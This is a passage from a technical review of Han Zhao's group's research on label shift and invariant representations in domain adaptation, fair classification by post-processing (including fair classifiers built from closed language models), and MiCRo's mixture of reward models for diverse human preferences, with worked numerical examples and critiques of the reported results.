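In the paper's experiment on digits with uneven labels, applying the true weights only to the discriminator's loss raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while rebalancing only the classifier's loss raised it to 84.5%. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from matching features in the wrong proportions, as the lower bound would suggest.

Reweighting does not correct conditional shift. In the counterexample, the label shares are equal, and a classifier that is perfect on the source predicts each label for half the target, so the estimated weights are exactly 1. The reweighted features match, but every target prediction is still wrong.

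### Later results on label shift and feature matching

In *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, Luo and Ren (2024) proved that if label shares differ between domains, no encoder can match the features both overall and within every label, unless it loses some of the distinction between labels. The overall feature distribution is a mixture of the distributions for each label, weighted by the label shares, so changing the shares changes the mixture even when the distribution for each label stays the same.

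They also showed that when label proportions differ between domains, no encoder can make the joint distribution of features and labels match, because changing the inputs does not change those proportions. A joint match requires reweighting, but a good classifier does not require a joint match. Luo and Ren note that if features match within each label and different labels do not overlap, some classifier is perfect in both domains, whatever the label proportions.

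Matching whole feature distributions still does well on benchmarks. In *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, Wang and Mao (2024) derived tighter bounds on target error from f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their method reached 70.2% accuracy on Office-Home, compared with 57.6% for DANN and 46.1% without adaptation. It also beat a competing method combined with a technique designed for label shift. These results are consistent with the lower bound because, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out, the standard benchmark datasets have fairly balanced labels. Wang and Mao's bounds also depend on the smallest joint error, or optionally on the disagreement between labelling rules, and neither can be determined from unlabelled data.

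### The most that invariant features can retain

Fairness and domain adaptation are both cases of a more general problem, in which features should predict a label Y and reveal nothing about an attribute A. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculated how much information about a yes-or-no label such features can keep. If the input determines both Y and A, the maximum is

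H(Y) − Δ × H(A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and Δ is the difference between the two base rates.

For two hospitals of equal size with base rates of 50% and 90%, H(Y) is 0.88 bits, H(A) is 1 bit and Δ is 0.4. Invariant features can keep at most 0.48 bits, slightly more than half the information about the disease. In the best case, the features determine the diagnosis for 60% of patients. For the other 40%, the diagnosis depends on which hospital the patient attends, and invariant features contain no information about the hospital.

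Unlike the joint error, this measure takes the sizes of the domains into account. If one hospital supplied 90% of the patients, H(A) would fall to 0.47 bits and the loss to 0.19. The result also applies to domain generalization, where a model is trained on several labelled domains and then applied to a new one. Hiding the domain can then raise the error even on the training domains. For numerical predictions with squared error, the minimum loss is the variance of Y times the square of its correlation with A. If the correlation is 0.5, the loss is at least a quarter of the variance. Developers can also use the formulas to show that an encoder is worse than it needs to be, by estimating how much its features reveal about Y and A.

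### Gradual adaptation and moment alignment

Zhao's group has also studied how to adapt in small steps when two domains are very different. In gradual self-training, a classifier is trained on the source domain and then predicts labels for a slightly different, unlabelled domain. A new classifier is trained on those predictions and labels the next domain, and this repeats until the target is reached. A model could learn to read upside-down digits this way, by training on digits rotated slightly further at each step.

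Mistakes can build up along the way, and an earlier analysis had allowed the error to grow exponentially with the number of steps T. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved that it grows at most linearly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the target error is

source error + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT).

Here n is the number of unlabelled examples per domain, and Δ is now the average Wasserstein distance between neighbouring domains, which is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. TΔ is the length of the whole path, so the best intermediate domains lie on the shortest route. With more steps, some of the other terms grow because there are more errors in the labels, while others shrink because there is more data.

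*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) had left open how to construct such a route when no intermediate data exist. He and colleagues construct one by pairing source and target examples to minimize the total distance between partners, then generating points between them. This improved on ordinary gradual self-training on four datasets, especially when few real intermediate domains were available. The method assumes a feature space in which the relation between features and labels never changes. Minimizing distance alone does not ensure that paired examples share a label. In the 2019 counterexample, the shortest route moves every source point two units to the right, onto a target point with the opposite label.

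*Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025), a paper on domain generalization from Zhao's group, still matches features, but less directly. It matches the slope and curvature of the loss across the training domains, which describe how the loss changes with the parameters of the final classifier. If the domains' losses have the same shape near a good classifier, that classifier should do well on all of them. The slope depends on the averages of the features and the curvature on their squares and products, so matching slope and curvature also brings these statistics closer together across domains.

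On five image collections, the method averaged 71.5%, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training. About two thirds of that gain came from one artificial dataset of coloured digits. CORAL, an older method that matches feature covariances directly, averaged 68.7%, slightly worse than no matching. The new method's guarantee holds only if the unseen domain is a mixture of the training domains, which Chen, Si and colleagues say may be false or impossible to verify in practice.

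## Fair classifiers and preference models for language models

Zhao and his coauthors matched features within each label for fairness before they did so for domain adaptation. In the bank example, the encoder would give repayers similar features across the two groups, and do the same for defaulters, while keeping repayers distinguishable from defaulters. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* introduced CFair, a method that trains the encoder to do this using two discriminators. One predicts the group of people with a positive label, and the other predicts the group of people with a negative label.

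If the features match exactly within each label, every classifier built on them satisfies equalized odds. The gap in approval rates is then at most the gap in base rates. Equal error rates require something more. Let FPR be the false positive rate and FNR the share of repayers whom the bank refuses, both now the same in each group. The groups' error rates differ by

|p₀ − p₁| × |FPR − FNR|.

If two groups have base rates of 60% and 20%, and a classifier has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30% on both, its error rates are 22% and 14%. If the FPR and FNR were both 20%, the error rate would be 20% for each group. When positive labels are rare, ordinary training tends to produce few false positives and many false negatives. CFair therefore minimises the balanced error, FPR + FNR, which weights both labels equally however rare one is. Minimising this sum limits how far apart the two rates can be,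 but does not force them to be equal.

On the Adult census data, the other methods left a gap of about 12 percentage points between the error rates of men and women. CFair nearly closed it at the highest weight on the discriminators' loss, but its joint error was higher. A likely reason is that balanced training produces more false positives. These raise women's error rate the most, because few women in the data have a positive label. On the COMPAS data, where the two labels are almost equally common, CFair lost less accuracy than the other fair methods.

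### The smallest possible error on noisy data

Zhao and his coauthors ruled out post-processing for CFair because it required knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. He later returned to post-processing, and his NSF project now extends it. In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) calculated the smallest error any classifier can have under statistical parity when the data are noisy, a case in which the 2019 bound is loose.

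Suppose a bank knows each applicant's true probability of repaying, but not who will actually repay. It has 100 applicants from each group.

| Probability of repaying | Applicants in group 0 | Applicants in group 1 | Most accurate decision | Best decision under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 20 | Approve | Approve |
| 60% | 30 | 0 | Approve | Refuse |
| 40% | 0 | 30 | Refuse | Approve |
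| 10% | 20 | 50 | Refuse | Refuse |

Without a fairness requirement, the bank approves 80 people in group 0 and 20 in group 1, and expects 19 mistakes in each group. The best way to reach parity is to approve 50 in each, which raises the expected mistakes to 25 per group and the joint error from 0.38 to 0.50. The base rates are 65% and 35%, so the 2019 bound guarantees only that the joint error under parity is at least 0.30. Under parity, the bank also refuses people in group 0 who are more likely to repay than some it approves in group 1.

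Xian and colleagues find the best rule by treating decisions as movements. They place each applicant on a line from 0 to 1 according to the probability of repaying. Approval moves the applicant to 1, and refusal moves the applicant to 0. Approving someone at 0.6 is a move of 0.4, which is also the probability that the approval is a mistake. A group's error rate is therefore the average distance moved. For a given split into approvals and refusals, the lowest possible error rate is the Wasserstein distance between the group's probabilities and that split.

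Under statistical parity, both groups must end with the same split. The best split has the smallest total distance to the two groups' distributions, with each distance weighted by the group's size. This kind of average of distributions is called a Wasserstein barycenter. In the example, it puts half the applicants at each end of the line. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) had already given a similar result for numerical predictions, where the final distribution may lie anywhere on the line. The classification theorem also covers several groups and several labels. When outcomes are certain, everyone starts at an end of the line, and the problem reduces to the TV-Barycenter described earlier.

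With noise, the difference in base rates no longer determines how many errors parity adds. Suppose a third of each group would repay, but the bank knows exactly who they are in one group, while everyone in the other has the same one-in-three chance. The most accurate rule approves a third of the first group and nobody in the second, so parity adds errors even though the base rates are equal. If instead everyone in one group is certain to repay and everyone in the other has an even chance, approving them all satisfies parity without adding errors, even though the base rates differ.

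Developers train an ordinary model to estimate the probabilities, compute the barycenter by linear programming and use it to convert each group's scores. Poor estimates add errors but do not violate parity. On four datasets, the method achieved smaller gaps in prediction rates than FairProjection, the only earlier post-processing method that could handle many groups and labels. Some disparity remained on the more complex tasks. Xian and colleagues suspect this was mainly because small groups had too little data.

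### A linear rule when group membership is unknown

The barycenter method still needs each applicant's group. Xian and Zhao removed this requirement with an algorithm called LinearPost, which also covers equalized odds. They proved that, under mild conditions, the most accurate fair classifier gives person x the label y with the smallest value of

r(x, y) + Σₖ g(x, k) w(y, k).

Here r(x, y) is the probability that label y is wrong for this person, and g(x, k) is the probability that the person belongs to group k. The weight w(y, k) is a fixed penalty or discount for giving label y to members of group k. Linear programming finds the weights. Once both sets of probabilities are available, this step needs only unlabelled records.

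For loans under statistical parity, the rule amounts to a threshold on the probability of repaying. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 for group 0 and 0.3 for group 1. An applicant with an estimated 75% chance of belonging to group 0, based on their record, needs a repayment probability of at least 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. Equalized odds also depends on true labels, so its rule uses the joint probability of group and label.

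The main condition is that ties between labels almost never occur. If many applicants have the same score, exact parity may require approving only some of them. LinearPost breaks such ties by adding a tiny random number to each score, so two people with identical records can receive different decisions. Xian and Zhao suggest accepting approximate parity where that would seem unfair.

LinearPost has to estimate the group in order to correct for it, whereas fair representation learning tries to hide the group from the classifier. If the estimates are inaccurate, the disparity can exceed the limit the developer set, though individual guesses may be wrong as long as the probabilities are well calibrated.

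### Fair classifiers from closed language models

People can now build a classifier by describing a task to a language model, with few or no training examples. Companies do not release the weights or internal features of many leading models, so outsiders cannot apply methods such as CFair to them. One alternative is to ask the model to be fair. *Inducing Group Fairness in LLM-Based Decisions* (2024) found that with such prompts, false positive rates were still about 40% higher for Muslim and Jewish groups than for the Christian majority.

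Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, instead use the language model to supply the probabilities that LinearPost needs. To predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute, they proceed as follows:

1. Write out the person's census record in plain language, leaving out sex and race, and ask a multiple-choice question about income. Then ask for the person's sex twice, once supposing a high income and once supposing a low one.
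2. Read the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter.
3. Multiply these to get the joint probabilities of income and sex. If the model gives a 30% chance of a high income, and a 20% chance that a high earner with this record is a woman, the probability of "high income and female" is 6%.
4. Calibrate the four joint probabilities by fitting a logistic regression to examples with known income and sex. The raw probabilities can depend on the wording of the prompt and may not match the population.
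5. Train a small fair classifier on the calibrated probabilities, leaving the language model unchanged.

New cases go through the same questions, and the person's sex is no longer needed. The experiments used three open models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Gemma 3) and one closed model, GPT-4o. The team combined them with LinearPost and two algorithms that enforce fairness during training, Reductions and MinDiff. They tested statistical parity, equalized odds, and the weaker criteria that equalize only true positive rates or only false positive rates.

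The table shows how unfair the most accurate classifiers were. Each figure is the largest difference between groups, in percentage points, except the CivilComments figure, which is a weighted average. The classifier may differ from column to column.

| Dataset and task | Groups | Statistical parity | True or false positive rate | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income | Sex | 17.7 | 5.3 (true) | 8.3 |
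| ACSIncome: income | Race, five categories | 30.5 | 37.4 (true) | 31.5 |
| COMPAS: reoffending | Black and white defendants | 22.0 | 13.8 (false) | 21.8 |
| BiasBios: occupation, 28 options | Sex | 9.0 | not tested | 49.0 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Religion mentioned | not tested | 0.7 (false) | not tested |

Xian and colleagues plot accuracy against disparity for the corrected classifiers but do not tabulate the remaining gaps. The fairness algorithms generally achieved better trade-offs than a baseline that mixes an uncorrected classifier with one that always predicts the most common label. Results tended to improve with more capable language models.

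With the open models, the team could compare their method with training on the model's internal features. Their method did better, probably because it uses only four numbers per person on the Adult data, compared with 4,096 internal features in the smaller Llama model. The advantage depends on scarce data. On Adult, their method was the best option with fewer than 1,000 training examples. With more data, a classifier trained directly on the census columns overtook it, and with the most data, training on the internal features worked best. The four numbers evidently leave out information that a classifier with enough examples can use.

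Leaving out the questions about group membership made the results worse in nearly all cases, as one would expect from the theory of LinearPost. In the exceptions, the questions may have added little information. On COMPAS, the language model's answers predicted race with a balanced accuracy of only 65.6%, where guessing would give 50%. On BiasBios, the occupation probabilities alone predicted sex with 87.7% accuracy.

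The method still requires labelled examples that record group membership, which many organisations do not collect. The main experiments used between 2,000 and 20,000 examples. The method also requires output probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide, according to *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*. GPT-4o provided probabilities for only the 20 most likely options, so Xian and colleagues had to fill in an arbitrary low value for missing occupations. They suggest estimating the probabilities by asking the same question many times or by asking the model how confident it is, but they did not test either approach. Newer models have since replaced all four that they used, and the size of the benefit with current models is unknown.

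### The limits of a single reward model

Groups of people can also differ in what they want from a language model. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer and train a reward model to score answers accordingly. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b, for a prompt x, as

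P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))),

where r is the reward. Equal rewards mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2.2 means 90%. The formula assumes that a single reward function describes everyone.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, a paper from Zhao's group that won an Outstanding Paper award at the language-processing conference EMNLP, proved that this assumption has a cost. Suppose the population consists of K subgroups, each with its own reward function and each making up at least a share ρ of the people for every prompt. Then any single Bradley–Terry model satisfies

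loss ≥ H + 2ρKV.

The loss is the cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the choice a person made. H is the loss that would remain if the model were given each person's subgroup and that subgroup's exact preferences. V measures how much the subgroups disagree. Shen and colleagues write V in terms of reward differences, but the argument is easier to follow if V is the variance of the subgroups' preference probabilities.

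The loss exceeds H by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each subgroup's preferences and the model's prediction. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. A single prediction cannot match several different probabilities, so the average stays above zero. For example, suppose half of users prefer the shorter of two answers with probability 90% and the other half with probability 10%. Then H is 0.325, V is 0.16 and the bound is 0.645. The best single model predicts 50% for everyone and has a loss of 0.693.

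Like the preference theorem, Zhao and Gordon's fairness bound gives a minimum error for one predictor that serves several groups. In both, the minimum grows with the difference between the groups, regardless of model size or the amount of data. But the fairness bound comes from an imposed requirement, so even a bank with perfect information cannot avoid it. The loss in the preference theorem comes from missing information, because the model isn't told whose choice it is predicting. If it were, the loss could fall to H. The counterexample from domain adaptation is a closer parallel, since its encoder mapped source and target inputs with opposite labels to the same features, and knowing the domain would have solved the problem.

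### MiCRo's mixture of reward models

MiCRo replaces the single reward function with several and learns when to use each one. In the first stage, Shen and colleagues attach several small scoring layers, called heads, to an existing reward model, which stays fixed. A small network, the router, assigns each head a weight based on the prompt, and the predicted preference is the weighted average of the heads' predictions. A penalty discourages the router from relying on one head. Training needs only ordinary comparisons, without any record of who made them or why.

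A mixture can represent some patterns that a single reward function cannot. If three equal subgroups rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single set of scores reproduces this cycle. Researchers outside Zhao's group are also looking for alternatives to Bradley–Terry, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the cyclic part of preferences from the rest. However, without information about which kind of user is asking, a mixture would also predict 50% for the users who disagree about short answers.

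The second stage therefore gives the router some context, such as an instruction that the answer should be technically accurate. For each of a small number of labelled comparisons, the Hedge algorithm multiplies every head's weight by e^(−loss/τ) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With τ = 1, two equally weighted heads that assigned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the chosen answer would get weights of two thirds and one third. The experiments used τ values of 0.001 or less, so nearly all the weight went to the best head. The router then learns to predict these weights from the prompt and context, using 50 examples per criterion.

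Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on HelpSteer2 and RPR, two collections in which each comparison is judged on a particular criterion, such as correctness or humour. The table gives the average share of comparisons that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo | 78.3% | 82.2% |
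| ARMO | 71.1% | 84.0% |

Zhao also helped develop ARMO, a larger reward model from 2024 trained on more than 500,000 detailed ratings. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a paper on interpretable rewards by other researchers, cites ARMO among earlier work.

Much of the 16-point gain on RPR comes from a weak baseline. Shen and colleagues built the training set by pooling judgments made under different criteria and dropping pairs on which all criteria agreed, so the single model learned from contradictory examples. It favoured creative answers and chose correctly only 33% of the time on scientific rigour, worse than chance. MiCRo scored 81% on scientific rigour but 75% on storytelling, where the single model had scored 84%. Single models trained on two other datasets scored 77.5% and 80.0% on RPR, and MiCRo improved on them by only 3.8 and 1.0 points. The paper also reports a 40% improvement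 on RPR, but that figure uses the best head for each criterion, selected on the test data before any routing.

These experiments tested whether a model can follow a stated criterion, which is easier than working out what a particular user wants. The context was explicit and partly synthetic, whereas real users often reveal their preferences only indirectly during a conversation. Shen and colleagues also warn that some heads may learn harmful preferences because nobody specifies what each head should learn, and they call for safety checks before use.
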